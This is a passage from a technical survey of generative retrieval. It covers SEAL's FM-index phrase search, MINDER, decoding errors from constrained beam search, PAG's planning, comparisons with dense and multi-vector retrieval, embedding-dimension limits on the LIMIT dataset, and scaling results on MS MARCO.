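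Suppose the model gives "4" a probability of 0.6 as the first digit, "5" a probability of 0.3 and "8" a probability of 0.1. No docid starts with 5, so the system sets that probability to zero. Many systems then rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, which gives "4" about 0.86 and "8" about 0.14. After "4", the system allows only "1" and "7".

Prefix trees suit identifiers that have a fixed beginning, but are a poor fit for n-grams, which can start anywhere in a text. A 100-token passage would need 100 paths, one from each token to the end of the passage, containing 5,050 tokens in total.

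### SEAL: any phrase as an identifier

*Autoregressive Search Engines* (Bevilacqua et al., 2022) solved this problem with a different data structure. In its system, SEAL, every n-gram in a passage is one of that passage's identifiers. A language model reads the query and writes phrases that a relevant passage is likely to contain, and SEAL looks up the passages that contain them.

The lookup uses an FM-index, a compressed index of a whole text. Ferragina and Manzini introduced it in 2000, and according to *Full-text and Keyword Indexes for String Searching* (2015), it takes up less space than the text itself while still allowing fast searches. Bevilacqua and colleagues explain it with the string CABAC. Add an end mark, here #, write down every rotation of the string, and sort the rotations alphabetically with # first:

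| Row | Rotation | First letter | Last letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | #CABAC | # | C |
| 2 | ABAC#C | A | C |
| 3 | AC#CAB | A | B |
| 4 | BAC#CA | B | A |
| 5 | C#CABA | C | A |
| 6 | CABAC# | C | # |

The index stores only the first and last columns. In each row, the last letter comes just before the first letter in the original string. Equal letters appear in the same order in both columns, so the second A in the first column and the second A in the last are the same A in the original string.

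A search for "AC" starts from its last letter. Rows 5 and 6 begin with C, and their last letters are A and #, so one of the two Cs has an A in front of it. That A is the second A in the last column, so it corresponds to the second A in the first column, in row 3, which begins with AC. Row 3's last letter is B, so the string also contains "BAC". The number of steps depends on the length of the phrase, not on the size of the collection. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) uses the same structure to search for exact n-grams in text at internet scale.

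SEAL uses the index to limit which tokens the model can generate next, so every phrase the model writes exists somewhere in the collection. It then uses the index to find where each phrase occurs.

In SEAL, the model generates the phrases to search for, and the documents stay outside it in an FM-index. This index contains the complete text in compressed form, and the text can be recovered from it, so SEAL does not replace the search index with the model's weights.

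### How SEAL turns phrases into a ranking

A phrase such as "in the" may be very likely given the query and still be useless, because it occurs everywhere. SEAL therefore compares the probability P(n|q) that the model gives an n-gram n for the query q with P(n), the n-gram's frequency in the collection divided by the total number of tokens:

$$w(n,q) = \max\left(0,\ \log \frac{P(n \mid q)\,(1-P(n))}{P(n)\,(1-P(n \mid q))}\right)$$

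Suppose the model gives both "villain Sauron" and "the" a probability of 0.1. If "villain Sauron" makes up one millionth of the collection, its weight is 11.6. If "the" makes up a twentieth, its weight is 0.75.

A passage's score adds up the contributions of the generated n-grams that it contains:

$$W(d,q) = \sum_{n \in K^{(d)}} w(n,q)^{\alpha} \cdot \mathrm{cover}(n, K^{(d)})$$

Here $K^{(d)}$ is the set of these n-grams, excluding any that occur only where a higher-scoring one does. In the standard configuration α is 2, so the two weights above become 135 and 0.56. The factor "cover" reduces the contribution of n-grams that repeat words from higher-scoring ones. For example, an n-gram with four different tokens, only one of them new, counts for 40% of its value. Without this factor, the same words would add repeatedly to a repetitive passage's score.

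Adding up several phrases turned out to matter most. *Multiview Identifiers Enhanced Generative Retrieval* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) lists results for the Google questions on 21 million Wikipedia passages. The table gives the share of questions for which the first 5, 20 or 100 passages include one with the answer.

| System | First 5 | First 20 | First 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSI | 28.3 | 47.3 | 65.5 |
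| SEAL, best n-gram by model probability | 40.5 | 60.2 | 73.1 |
| SEAL, best n-gram, frequency included | 43.9 | 65.8 | 81.1 |
| SEAL, sum over n-grams | 61.3 | 76.2 | 86.3 |
| MINDER | 65.8 | 78.3 | 86.7 |

### MINDER: adding titles and questions

MINDER, by Li and colleagues, extends SEAL. N-grams must be contiguous, but the match between a question and a passage may depend on words from several sentences. In the paper's example, one sentence of a passage describes the song "Does He Love You" as the first single from the album "Greatest Hits Volume Two", and another says the song is about a love triangle. No n-gram of reasonable length connects the two, but a pseudo-query does: "What is the first song in the album Greatest Hits Volume Two about?"

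MINDER puts each passage's title, text and pseudo-queries into one FM-index, with markers showing where each title or pseudo-query begins and ends. The model runs on the query three times, each time with a prefix that specifies whether to generate a title, a piece of text or a pseudo-query. MINDER scores each passage by adding up the scores of all the generated strings that match it. Pseudo-queries get a fixed bonus because they are longer and so have lower probabilities, which would otherwise give them too little weight.

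On MS MARCO, where passages come from ordinary web pages, MINDER's Recall@5 was 29.5%, compared with 28.6% for BM25. MINDER's score was 24.9% with pseudo-queries alone, 18.7% with n-grams alone and 9.8% with titles alone. Titles work well on Wikipedia but are evidently of little help on the wider web.

All of MINDER's identifiers describe the same passage as a whole. *PDMR* (2026) instead gives a long document a separate identifier for each of its distinct passages, so a query about one passage can retrieve the document through that passage's identifier. It also needs only one round of generation, whereas MINDER needs one for each type of identifier.

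### Where n-grams fail

Text identifiers have the advantage that people can read them to see what went wrong. *Understanding and Debugging Failures in N-Gram-Based Generative Retrieval* (Takacs, Bracher and Vakulenko, 2026) analyzes failures of SEAL and MINDER this way on the Google questions and MS MARCO.

About 85% of the identifiers that the models generated were single tokens, which rarely point to one passage. Queries with a larger share of them had worse results. Takacs and colleagues suggest two possible causes without deciding between them. One is that longer strings always have lower probabilities, which favours short ones. The other is that the model starts a word that the collection doesn't contain and can't finish it. For example, it writes "enc" as the start of "encephalitis", but the index only allows "encode".

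A few identifiers accounted for much of the ranking score. Titles made up about 40% of SEAL's total score on the Wikipedia passages, so the system depends on good titles. In MINDER, pseudo-queries were 1.4% of the generated identifiers but 27.7% of the score. SEAL did best when many phrases contributed to a passage's score, with a Hits@1 of 48.6% for the passages with the most evenly spread scores and 29.6% for those where one phrase dominated. In *Generative Retrieval Overcomes Limitations of Dense Retrieval but Struggles with Identifier Ambiguity*, Bracher and Vakulenko (2026) also attribute both systems' errors on a harder version of LIMIT, a synthetic dataset, to phrases shared by relevant and irrelevant documents. Both systems had otherwise done well on LIMIT.

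Some failures come from what the model learned before it was trained on the collection. Asked who "The Last King of Scotland" is based on, SEAL returned passages about Scottish monarchs instead of Idi Amin. Asked about the capital of the Southern Song, a Chinese dynasty, it brought up country music and Tennessee.

SEAL's Hits@1 was 75.0% when its phrases included the answer to the question and 34.9% when they did not. Takacs and colleagues conclude that the model answers from memory and then finds a matching passage, rather than looking anything up. The gap could also arise because easy questions lead to both correct answers and correct passages. Even so, a system that can write any phrase from the collection can also write the answer, so its retrieval is not fully separate from closed-book answering.

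### Two ways to lose the best document

Semantic identifiers and numbers have a different problem, which arises even when the model's probabilities are exactly right. For example, a collection might have 15 documents whose identifiers start with either code A or code B. Fourteen start with A, each with a 0.05 probability of being the document the searcher wants, and one starts with B, with a probability of 0.30.

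| | Documents | Best document | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code A | 14 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Code B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The probability of a first code is the sum of the probabilities of all documents whose identifiers start with it. Beam search, which GENRE also used, keeps only the k most probable partial identifiers at each step. With k = 1, it keeps A, at 0.70, and drops B. The search can then no longer reach the best document, which is under B and is six times as probable as any other. A beam of two would keep B here, but with thousands of codes the search can still lose the best document this way at any practical beam width.

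Suppose documents are removed until one is left under each code, and the model isn't retrained. The remaining document under A had a probability of 0.05 and the one under B had 0.30, so the correct probabilities are now 0.05/0.35 = 0.14 for A and 0.30/0.35 = 0.86 for B. The prefix tree still allows both as first codes, and the model still gives A 0.70 and B 0.30, because it has no information that the other thirteen documents were removed.

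A wider beam doesn't necessarily help with this second error. If the system rescales the probabilities after each step, the one remaining continuation of A gets a probability of 1. The document under A then gets 0.70 and ranks first, even if the search keeps every beginning. Without rescaling, it would keep its original 0.05, and a beam of two would put the right document first.

### What Wu and colleagues proved

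In *Constrained Auto-Regressive Decoding Constrains Generative Retrieval*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) proved a general result about each of these errors. They assume an ideal model that assigns every possible document its exact probability of relevance, so that any remaining error must come from decoding.

The first result is about constraints. The actual collection is a random sample in which every possible document has the same chance p of being included, regardless of the query. The system removes invalid tokens at each step and rescales the rest. Wu and colleagues measure the error with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. In the example with one document under each code, it is 0.67. For a large number of codes, the divergence between the correct and the predicted distribution of the first code is at least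 about

$$\frac{0.05\,A}{p}, \qquad A = \left(\mathbb{E}_{d_1}\left[\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{d} P(d \mid d_1)^2}\,\right]\right)^2$$

where $d_1$ is the first code. A measures how concentrated relevance is among the documents behind a code. It is 1 if one document has all the probability and 1/n if n documents share it equally. With equal sharing, the bound comes to 0.05 divided by the average number of documents left under each code. So one document per code means an error of at least 0.05, and a hundred per code only 0.0005. The bound rises when a few documents hold most of the probability, as one would expect for a specific question.

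This result does not apply to a model trained on the same fixed collection it searches, because such a model can learn the correct probabilities directly. It matters for collections that change and for the idea of a single model that could search any collection given a list of valid docids.

The second result concerns beam search without constraints. There are k possible first codes, and n documents have identifiers starting with each one. Only λk documents are relevant, with λ far below 1, and they are scattered at random among the codes. Irrelevant documents get random scores between about 0.4 and 2.7, while a typical relevant document scores about $\sqrt{0.8n}$. The search ranks each code by the sum of its documents' scores. With high probability, the top-ranked code has a relevant document, so precision at the top is perfect. But the top λk codes include only about half of those with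 relevant documents.

One of the paper's simulations, with 2²⁵ (about 34 million) documents behind each code, shows why. The documents' scores add up to roughly 39 million per code, and this sum varies by about 3,700 from code to code by chance alone. A typical relevant document adds 5,200, which is often too little to lift its code above all the codes whose sums are high by chance, though the best relevant documents add enough.

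The result depends on the assumption about scores. If relevant documents score much higher, the failure does not occur, and in the simulations recall went from poor to perfect within a narrow range. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity. Training is meant to produce such high scores, so the theorem shows that even a perfect model can fail in this way, but it does not show that real models must.

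They also ran a check on MS MARCO with 256 first codes, using another model's scores as a stand-in for true relevance. For the standard test queries, the top-ranked code led to one of the 50 most relevant documents 90.5% of the time. The 50 top-ranked codes included 67.5% of all the codes that led to these documents. On two smaller sets of queries, the top 50 included 53.7% and 63.3%.

Concentrating relevance in fewer documents reduces the error from beam search, because the right branches stand out, but it increases the error from constraints when the collection changes.

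### Planning ahead

Each document has only one semantic identifier, so the document can't be retrieved once the beginning of that identifier drops out of the beam. This is less of a problem when a language model writes ordinary text, because if it drops one good phrasing of a sentence, it can usually find another. In *Planning Ahead in Generative Retrieval*, Zeng, Luo and Zamani (2024) observed the problem in RIPOR, the strongest generative retriever at the time. Even when RIPOR kept 1,000 beginnings at each step, it did worse than when it scored all 8.8 million MS MARCO passages one by one.

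PAG first quickly estimates the relevance of every document, then uses these estimates to guide the search. Each document has two identifiers: a sequence of eight codes from residual quantisation, and an unordered set of 64 tokens that represent its content.

1. The model reads the query once and gives every token in its vocabulary a weight. A document's quick score is the sum of the weights of its 64 tokens. Order doesn't matter, so this takes one step instead of eight.
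2. The system keeps the 1,000 documents with the highest quick scores.
3. Beam search then writes the code sequence. To the score of each beginning it adds the highest quick score among the kept documents that start that way.

In the example with codes A and B, we can use log probabilities in place of PAG's scores. A starts with ln 0.70 = −0.36 and B with ln 0.30 = −1.20. If the quick score is 1 for the best document under A and 2 for the best document under B, the totals are 0.64 for A and 0.80 for B, so a beam of one now keeps B. The quick score added to each code comes only from its best document, so fourteen mediocre documents can't outweigh a good one.

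PAG raised MRR@10 on MS MARCO to 38.5, from RIPOR's 33.3. It used a beam of 100 instead of 1,000 and ran 22 times as fast. With a beam of 10, it scored 37.9. PAG scored 34.9 without the quick scores, and the quick scores alone reached 30.3.

These figures don't measure how much of the gain comes from keeping documents that beam search would have dropped, because the quick scores also count towards the final ranking. There they add evidence from individual words that the codes may lack, and Zeng and colleagues credit this combination for the gain. Like SEAL and DGI, PAG also needs to store data about every document outside the model's weights. Its token sets take up most of its 3.27 gigabytes of index memory.

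### PAG under test

Two years later, Mekonnen, Li and colleagues (2026) reran the released model in *Lost in Decoding?* and got the same scores to within 0.2 points. They then changed the queries without changing their meaning. In this part of the study, the model scored 36.2 on the original MS MARCO queries, slightly less than in the reproduction.

| Query | MRR@10 | Overlap of the top 100 documents by quick score |
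|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.2 | |
| Words reordered | 35.0 | 77% |
| Paraphrased | 30.0 | 57% |
| Synonyms | 26.8 | 46% |
| Misspelled | 21.5 | 31% |

A spelling mistake can split a word into unfamiliar tokens, and then the tokens that should get high weights don't. More than two thirds of the top 100 documents changed when the query contained a spelling mistake.

An experiment by Mekonnen and colleagues suggests that the plan, which they describe as brittle, is only a small part of the problem. They gave the model the misspelled query together with the quick scores from the correctly spelled one. On MS MARCO, this recovered 1.5 of the 14.7 lost points, so most of the loss must occur while the model writes the codes. RIPOR, which does no planning, lost a larger share of its score to misspellings than PAG did, 48% compared with 41%. Recent dense retrievers lost between 18% and 26%.

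Queries in other languages were harder still. With the English collection and identifiers unchanged, PAG scored 9.0 for Dutch queries, 10.2 for German and 2.7 for Chinese. Without the quick scores, no language got above 4.6, so the quick scores helped even when they were poor. Training the model to give non-English queries the same token weights as their English versions raised the German score to 15.1 but barely helped with Chinese. Translating the queries into English first worked best, with scores of 23.0 for Dutch, 22.4 for German and 16.0 for Chinese.

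## Generating identifiers compared with matching vectors

The line between generative retrieval and dense retrieval is not always clear. For atomic identifiers it disappears altogether.

### Atomic identifiers

A model with atomic identifiers reads the query and computes a vector h, its final hidden state. Its output layer is a matrix with one column $w_d$ for each document d. The score of a document is the inner product (dot product) of its column with h, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

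$$P(d \mid q) = \frac{\exp(w_d^\top h)}{\sum_{d'} \exp(w_{d'}^\top h)}$$

Suppose h is (2, 1) for the question about the bad guy, and the columns for documents 41, 47 and 82 are (1.5, 0.5), (−0.5, 2) and (0, −1). Their inner products with h are the scores 3.5, 1 and −1, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.91, 0.08 and 0.01. Softmax never changes the order, so the model ranks documents by the inner product of a query vector and a document vector, as single-vector dense retrieval does. Nguyen and Yates (2023), in *Generative Retrieval as Dense Retrieval*, conclude that a model with atomic identifiers is no more expressive than a dense retriever.

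The two methods get their document vectors in different ways. A dense retriever computes them from the documents' text, so it can produce one for a document that wasn't in its training data. In DSI, the vectors start as random numbers and training adjusts them, so a new document has no meaningful vector. Nguyen and Yates removed this difference with their Tied-Atomic model, which computes each vector by running the document's text through the same T5 network that encodes the query. Like dense retrievers, it trains against sampled wrong documents.

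On the smaller version of NQ320K, prepared for the Neural Corpus Indexer, Tied-Atomic reached 65.3% Recall@1, compared with 60.0% for DSI with atomic identifiers and 65.9% for the Neural Corpus Indexer. An ordinary dense retriever with half as many parameters reached 64.5%, and its Recall@10 was higher than the Neural Corpus Indexer's, at 88.1% compared with 85.2%. The 2022 papers had reported much lower scores for dense retrievers, so part of the early advantage of generative retrieval probably came from weak baselines.

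### Identifiers with several tokens

The equivalence is less clear when the model writes an identifier in several steps. Nguyen and Yates compare semantic identifiers to a tree index, which dense systems use to save time. The index sorts document vectors into groups and subgroups, and the system searches only the groups whose centres are closest to the query. A generative model also picks a group, then a subgroup, by comparing vectors, but it computes a new hidden state after each code it writes, whereas a tree index uses the same query vector at every level.

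Wu, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Retrieval as Multi-Vector Dense Retrieval*, argue that this difference matters too much for the comparison to hold, and propose another. Multi-vector retrieval keeps one vector for each token of the query and of the document. In a general form that covers many such systems, the relevance of document d to query q is

$$\mathrm{rel}(d,q) = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} A_{ij}\; d_i^\top q_j$$

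where $d_i$ and $q_j$ are the token vectors and the alignment $A_{ij}$ determines how much each pair counts. ColBERT, the best-known system of this kind, sets $A_{ij}$ to 1 for the document token that best matches query token j and to 0 for all others.

In a generative model, the tokens $d_i$ are those of the identifier. The score of the token at position i is the inner product of its embedding $e_i$ (the fixed vector that the model keeps for that token) with the hidden state $h_i$. The decoder, the part of the network that writes the output, reads the query through a mechanism called cross-attention, which takes a weighted average of the query's token vectors. If $\alpha_{ij}$ are the weights and W is a matrix learned in training, then

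$$e_i^\top h_i = e_i^\top W \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, q_j = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,(W^\top e_i)^\top q_j$$

Adding this up over the positions gives the multi-vector formula, with the attention weights as the alignment.

For a small example, take the identifier "villain Sauron", two words of the query, and these inner products:

| | villain | Sauron |
|---|---|---|
| guy | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Rings | 0.2 | 0.7 |

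ColBERT finds the best match for each query word and adds the scores, 0.8 and 0.7, to get 1.5. The generative model instead takes each word of the identifier and computes a weighted average of its match scores with the query words. If the weights for "villain" are 0.9 on "guy" and 0.1 on "Rings", it contributes 0.74. If the weights for "Sauron" are 0.4 on "guy" and 0.6 on "Rings", it contributes 0.62, for a total of 1.36.

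The derivation relies on several simplifications. It assumes a single cross-attention layer, while real decoders stack many, and it leaves out the non-linear functions between layers. It treats the raw score $e_i^\top h_i$ as the relevance and ignores the softmax denominator, which depends on the scores of all other tokens. It also describes training, when the model receives the correct earlier tokens, and Wu, Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that it holds during decoding. The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ depend on the query and on the tokens written so far, so the formula puts little restriction on what the model can compute. The match with dense retrieval is exact for atomic identifiers, but here it is an analogy, useful for seeing where the methods differ.

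ColBERT's document vectors reflect the context of each word, while a generative model has only a fixed embedding for each identifier token. The two also differ in the direction of alignment. Wu, Wei and colleagues compared T5 versions of ColBERT and SEAL on ranking the correct document among 100 candidates from BM25. On NQ320K, ColBERT ranked it first for 61.3% of queries and SEAL for 47.4%. A version of ColBERT changed to align in SEAL's direction scored 53.2%, so the direction accounts for more than half of the gap on this dataset. On MS MARCO, it accounts for the whole gap.

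### How many combinations can vectors represent?

If generative retrieval is a different kind of retrieval, it should be able to do something that dense retrieval can't. The main candidate is returning any possible combination of documents, given the right query. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) examine whether a dense retriever could do this in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*. With n documents and k relevant ones per query, there are $\binom{n}{k}$ combinations, or 1,035 for 46 documents and k = 2.

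Suppose that all vectors have length 1, and that for every combination some query vector scores each relevant document at least 2γ higher than each irrelevant one. Then the number of dimensions d must satisfy

$$d \;\ge\; \frac{\ln \binom{n}{k}}{\ln(1 + 1/\gamma)}$$

The proof is a packing argument. Query vectors for two different combinations must lie at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around them don't overlap. All these balls fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ, which has room for at most $(1+1/\gamma)^d$ of them. With d fixed, a large enough collection has more combinations than this limit.

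Whether a fixed number of dimensions can represent every combination of relevant documents depends on the required gap in scores between relevant and irrelevant documents. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *$\mathbb{R}^{2k}$ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-$k$ Retrieval*, prove that without a required gap, the number of dimensions needed grows in proportion to k, the number of relevant documents, regardless of the collection's size. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, cite an older result that 2k + 1 dimensions are enough, so five dimensions can separate every pair of documents from the rest of a collection of any size. However, the gaps may be too small to be useful. For 46 documents in five dimensions, the construction they analyse guarantees a margin of only about one hundred-millionth.

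With a realistic gap, the number of dimensions required is still modest when k is small. At γ = 0.1, Weller and colleagues' formula gives at least 12 dimensions for pairs from a million documents and 52 for sets of ten, while current models have between several hundred and about 4,000. No number of dimensions would achieve this gap for sets of 100, although their table lists 425. A γ of 0.1 means a gap of 0.2, and Wang, Yin and colleagues show that in a large collection the gap can't exceed about $1/\sqrt{k}$, which is 0.1 for k = 100. Bangachev and colleagues show that the number of dimensions needed for the largest achievable margin grows in proportion to k log(n/k), so it rises slowly with the size of the collection.

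The limit is therefore real, but it mostly concerns queries with many relevant documents.

### LIMIT

Weller and colleagues built the LIMIT dataset to show the problem in plain language. Each of its 50,000 documents is a sentence listing about 50 things that one person likes, and each of its 1,000 queries asks about one thing, such as "Who likes Quokkas?" Each query has two relevant documents, both from the same set of 46, so the queries cover nearly all of the 1,035 possible pairs.

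Single-vector models do badly on this task, which a person with a search function would find trivial. None of those tested found more than 3% of the relevant documents in its first two results (Recall@2), and most found less than 20% in the first 100. Even on a version with only the 46 relevant documents, the best model's Recall@2 was below 60%. BM25's Recall@2 on the full dataset was 86%. But when Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the small version's documents with synonyms, BM25's score fell by 89%, compared with 39% for one of the dense models.

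Too few dimensions can't be the main reason for these failures. Weller and colleagues found that 12 dimensions were enough for the 46 documents when they adjusted the vectors directly, without any text, and the models that failed had 1,024 or more. Archish S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) also conclude in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* that dimensionality alone does not explain the failures.

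Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), at Stanford and Amazon, trace the difficulty to the step that turns a query into a vector. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy*, they kept a model's document vectors fixed and searched for the vector that would best separate each query's relevant documents from the rest. On nearly all of 20 datasets, including LIMIT, these vectors would have found at least 95% of the relevant documents, while the trained models rarely found more than 50%.

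The LIMIT experiment is especially clear because all 46 relevant documents appear in training and only the test queries are new. A fine-tuned single-vector dense model with 2,560 dimensions learned the training queries perfectly but scored 0.068 on new ones, while a fine-tuned multi-vector model scored 0.998. The multi-vector model can match the word "Quokkas" in a query directly to the same word in a document, whereas the single-vector model has to learn to place the query's vector near those of two people whose lists are otherwise unrelated.

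Multi-vector models also have an advantage in principle over single-vector models. Garg and Shiragur (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, construct queries and documents that multi-vector models can rank correctly with vectors of moderate total size, while a single vector would have to be exponentially large. This result and the derivation of Wu, Wei and colleagues do not together show that generative models have the same advantage, because ColBERT has a vector for every word of the document, while a typical semantic identifier has four to eight codes.

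### The argument that generative retrieval escapes the limit

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Generative Retrieval Overcome the Limitations of Dense Retrieval?*, argue that it does, for two reasons.

The first concerns the sample of wrong documents that dense retrievers train against. If the sample has K documents and the collection has N, the softmax denominator is too small by a factor of roughly N/K, so the model's probabilities become increasingly wrong as the collection grows. (The paper's theorem gets the direction of this error backwards, since leaving out other documents can only raise a document's probability, but the main point still holds.) A generative model avoids the problem because it normalises over all possible tokens at each step.

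However, dividing all of a query's scores by the wrong total does not change their order, so sampling can only harm the ranking indirectly, through what the model learns from it. Dense retrieval also doesn't require sampling, since DSI with atomic identifiers scores documents exactly as a dense retriever does and still normalises over all of them.

The second reason concerns what the models can represent. Put the scores of all queries for all documents into a table S, with one row per query and one column per document. A dense retriever with r dimensions computes S by multiplying a table of query vectors by a table of document vectors, so the rank of S (the number of its rows that are independent of each other) is at most r. If the true relevance scores have a higher rank, some error remains. Its smallest possible size is

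$$\min_{\mathrm{rank}(S)\le r} \lVert S - S^{*}\rVert_F^2 = \sum_{i>r} \sigma_i(S^{*})^2$$

where $S^{*}$ is the table of true scores and $\sigma_i$ are its singular values, which measure how much each independent pattern contributes to it.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a generative model can approximate any distribution of relevance as closely as one likes, given a suitable identifier length and decoder. The proof works down the prefix tree. Suppose the correct probabilities are 0.72 for document 41, 0.08 for 47 and 0.20 for 82. The decoder should give "4" a probability of 0.80 and "8" 0.20, and after "4" it should give "1" 0.9 and "7" 0.1. Multiplying along each path gives back the correct probabilities. A large enough decoder can approximate the probabilities at each step, so it can approximate the whole distribution.

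Both halves of this argument are correct, but they prove less than they seem to. The first half shows an error in the scores, not in the ranking. If a million queries each have their own single relevant document, a table with 1 for every relevant pair and 0 elsewhere has a matrix rank of one million. Two dimensions are still enough to rank every correct document first if each document is a different point on a circle and each query has the same vector as its document.

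The second half compares a dense retriever of fixed size with a decoder that can be as large as necessary. A dense retriever with unlimited dimensions could also represent any table of scores. Zhang and colleagues say their theorem is about capacity, not how much data or computation a model needs. It gives no guarantee for queries unlike those in training.

The result also depends on the kind of identifier. If every document has its own token, the scores are inner products again, and the limit on rank applies. Splitting the identifier into digits avoids this limit, because the model has only ten options at each step and a hidden state of several hundred numbers, so its output layer no longer restricts the result. The rest of the network then has to compute the right hidden state for every query and every partial identifier, and only experiments can show whether training can achieve that.

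Zhang and colleagues' experiments don't settle whether geometry is what holds trained dense retrievers back. The retrievers kept improving as the researchers increased the vectors to 1,024 dimensions, but this shows only that more dimensions help. When the researchers added candidate documents, the generative model lost less accuracy than the dense one on Natural Questions, but they had restricted the dense model to 128 dimensions.

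### Generative models on LIMIT

Bracher and Vakulenko ran SEAL and MINDER on LIMIT. With standard beam search, Recall@2 was 0.92 for SEAL and 0.96 for MINDER. It was 0.86 for BM25, 0.23 for a multi-vector model not trained on the dataset, and at most 0.03 for the single-vector models.

They then made the dataset harder. For each of the 46 relevant documents, a language model wrote a decoy that mentions the same person and items without expressing the same preferences. In one document, Olinda Posso likes bagels, hot chocolate and pumpkin seeds. In its decoy, she likes to imagine a utopia in which bagels levitate above rivers of hot chocolate. LIMIT-H contains one copy of each decoy, and LIMIT-HS contains two. The table gives average Recall@2 over three versions of each dataset, with the verbs "likes", "owns" and "touches".

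| System | LIMIT | LIMIT-H | LIMIT-HS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL, beam search | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| MINDER, beam search | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| MINDER, ideal pseudo-queries | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| BM25 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

(The paper's abstract gives 0.51 for generative models and 0.21 for BM25 with hard negatives. These are the LIMIT-HS figures, and the 0.51 requires the ideal pseudo-queries.)

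On LIMIT-H, four documents mention the item in each query, two relevant ones and two decoys. SEAL and MINDER nearly always find these four, with a Recall@4 of 0.95 or more, but they do only slightly better than chance at telling the relevant documents from the decoys. Picking two of the four at random would give a Recall@2 of 0.50. For the question "Who likes Hot Chocolate?", MINDER generated only the phrase "Hot Chocolate", which also appears in the decoys. BM25 does worse than chance because it tends to rank the decoys higher.

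SEAL's original decoding method scored zero on LIMIT-H. It counts every partial phrase the search comes across, which came to about 50 per document, compared with fewer than two under beam search. Nearly all the extra phrases occurred only in the decoys, whose text is more varied than a plain list.

Bracher and Vakulenko attribute the success on the original LIMIT to "high-dimensional parametric memory", meaning that the model's weights hold relations between queries and documents that a single vector can't. This is unlikely, because they used two models fine-tuned on Wikipedia questions and trained neither on LIMIT. The people in LIMIT have randomly assigned names and tastes, so the weights cannot store who likes quokkas. The same weights also worked with "likes", "owns" and "touches", when only the text in the FM-index changed.

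Both models use that full-text index at each step of decoding. For "Who likes Quokkas?", the model only has to copy "Quokkas" from the query, and the index supplies the two documents that contain it. Bracher and Vakulenko similarly explain that each item identifies the complete set of relevant documents. The weights help the model choose which words of the query to search for, which may be why SEAL and MINDER beat BM25. The version of LIMIT with synonyms would better test what the weights contribute, since copying a word from the query would no longer work.

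These results also do not test Zhang and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that every document has exactly one identifier and that the model has trained on similar queries. In SEAL, one phrase can belong to thousands of documents. A proper test would train a model like DSI on the LIMIT documents. Bracher and Vakulenko avoided training on LIMIT because a model could memorise the dataset, but DSI indexes a collection by memorising it. The usual synthetic queries would also be a problem, because a question generator given these documents would write "Who likes Quokkas?", which is the test query. A high score would then mainly show that the weights can store about 2.5 million person-item pairs.

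## How performance changes with the size of the collection and the model

DSI and its first successors worked with a few hundred thousand documents at most. Pradeep and colleagues used the same methods to train models on three versions of MS MARCO, with 100,000, one million and all 8.8 million passages, and tested them on the same 6,980 queries. All three versions contain the correct passages for these queries, so the larger ones add only wrong passages.

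The table gives MRR@10. The generative models are T5 models with 220 million parameters, trained only on synthetic queries, 40 for each passage.

| System | 100,000 passages | 1 million | 8.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 65.3 | 41.3 | 18.4 |
| BM25, synthetic queries added to the passages | 80.4 | 56.6 | 27.2 |
| Dense retriever | 83.2 | 60.7 | 34.8 |
| Generative, one token per passage | 80.3 | 55.8 | 24.2 |
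| Generative, arbitrary numbers | 78.7 | 55.4 | 13.3 |
| Generative, semantic identifiers | 78.5 | 54.0 | 11.8 |

Every system did worse on the full collection of 8.8 million passages, but the generative models lost more than the dense retriever. On 100,000 passages they were within five points of it, and on the full collection the best of them was more than ten points behind. Giving each passage its own token helped at that size, probably because the 8.8 million extra tokens brought the model to 7 billion parameters.

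The paper's introduction describes a steeper fall, from 82.4 to 26.7, but the two figures come from different systems. The first comes from a small model that uses one token per passage and was trained on 100 synthetic queries for each. The second comes from a 2.8-billion-parameter model that generates arbitrary numbers to identify passages and was trained on 40 queries for each.

The best generative system on the full collection had 2.8 billion parameters and used arbitrary numbers as docids. With docids of this kind, MRR@10 rose from 13.3 at 220 million parameters to 21.4 at 783 million and 26.7 at 2.8 billion, then fell to 24.3 at 11 billion. Pradeep and colleagues found the drop surprising, because the largest model should have done best if the only problem was that the weights lacked room for the collection. They used the same training settings for every size, and these may not have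 suited the largest model. Even the best model, which was trained on synthetic queries, scored slightly below BM25 using an ordinary word index with such queries added.

Better training and decoding have since closed most of the gap at this size. When Mekonnen and colleagues reran PAG, the system that plans ahead with quick scores, on all 8.8 million passages, it reached 38.6 on NDCG@10, a measure that gives more credit the higher the relevant documents rank. The best dense retriever in their comparison, CL-DRD, scored 38.2, and Qwen3-8B, a much larger and newer one, scored 36.8. On two smaller sets of queries, Qwen3-8B scored 76.3 and 74.3, ahead of PAG's 70.3 and 70.1. The 2023 results therefore showed the limits of the early training methods, and didn't establish that a model's weights can't index millions of passages.

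### Curves for model size

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training and Inference Scaling Laws in Generative Retrieval*, looked for a formula that predicts how much a larger model helps. They tested a design like MINDER, which generates n-grams, on Wikipedia, and one like RIPOR, which generates sequences of codes, on a million MS MARCO passages. The models were T5 in five sizes and LLaMA-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

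Measures such as Recall@k only change when a document moves past a cutoff, so Cai and colleagues used a smoother one, the contrastive generation loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CGL}} = -\log \frac{\sum_{d^-} \mathcal{L}(q, d^-)}{\mathcal{L}(q, d^+) + \sum_{d^-} \mathcal{L}(q, d^-)}$$

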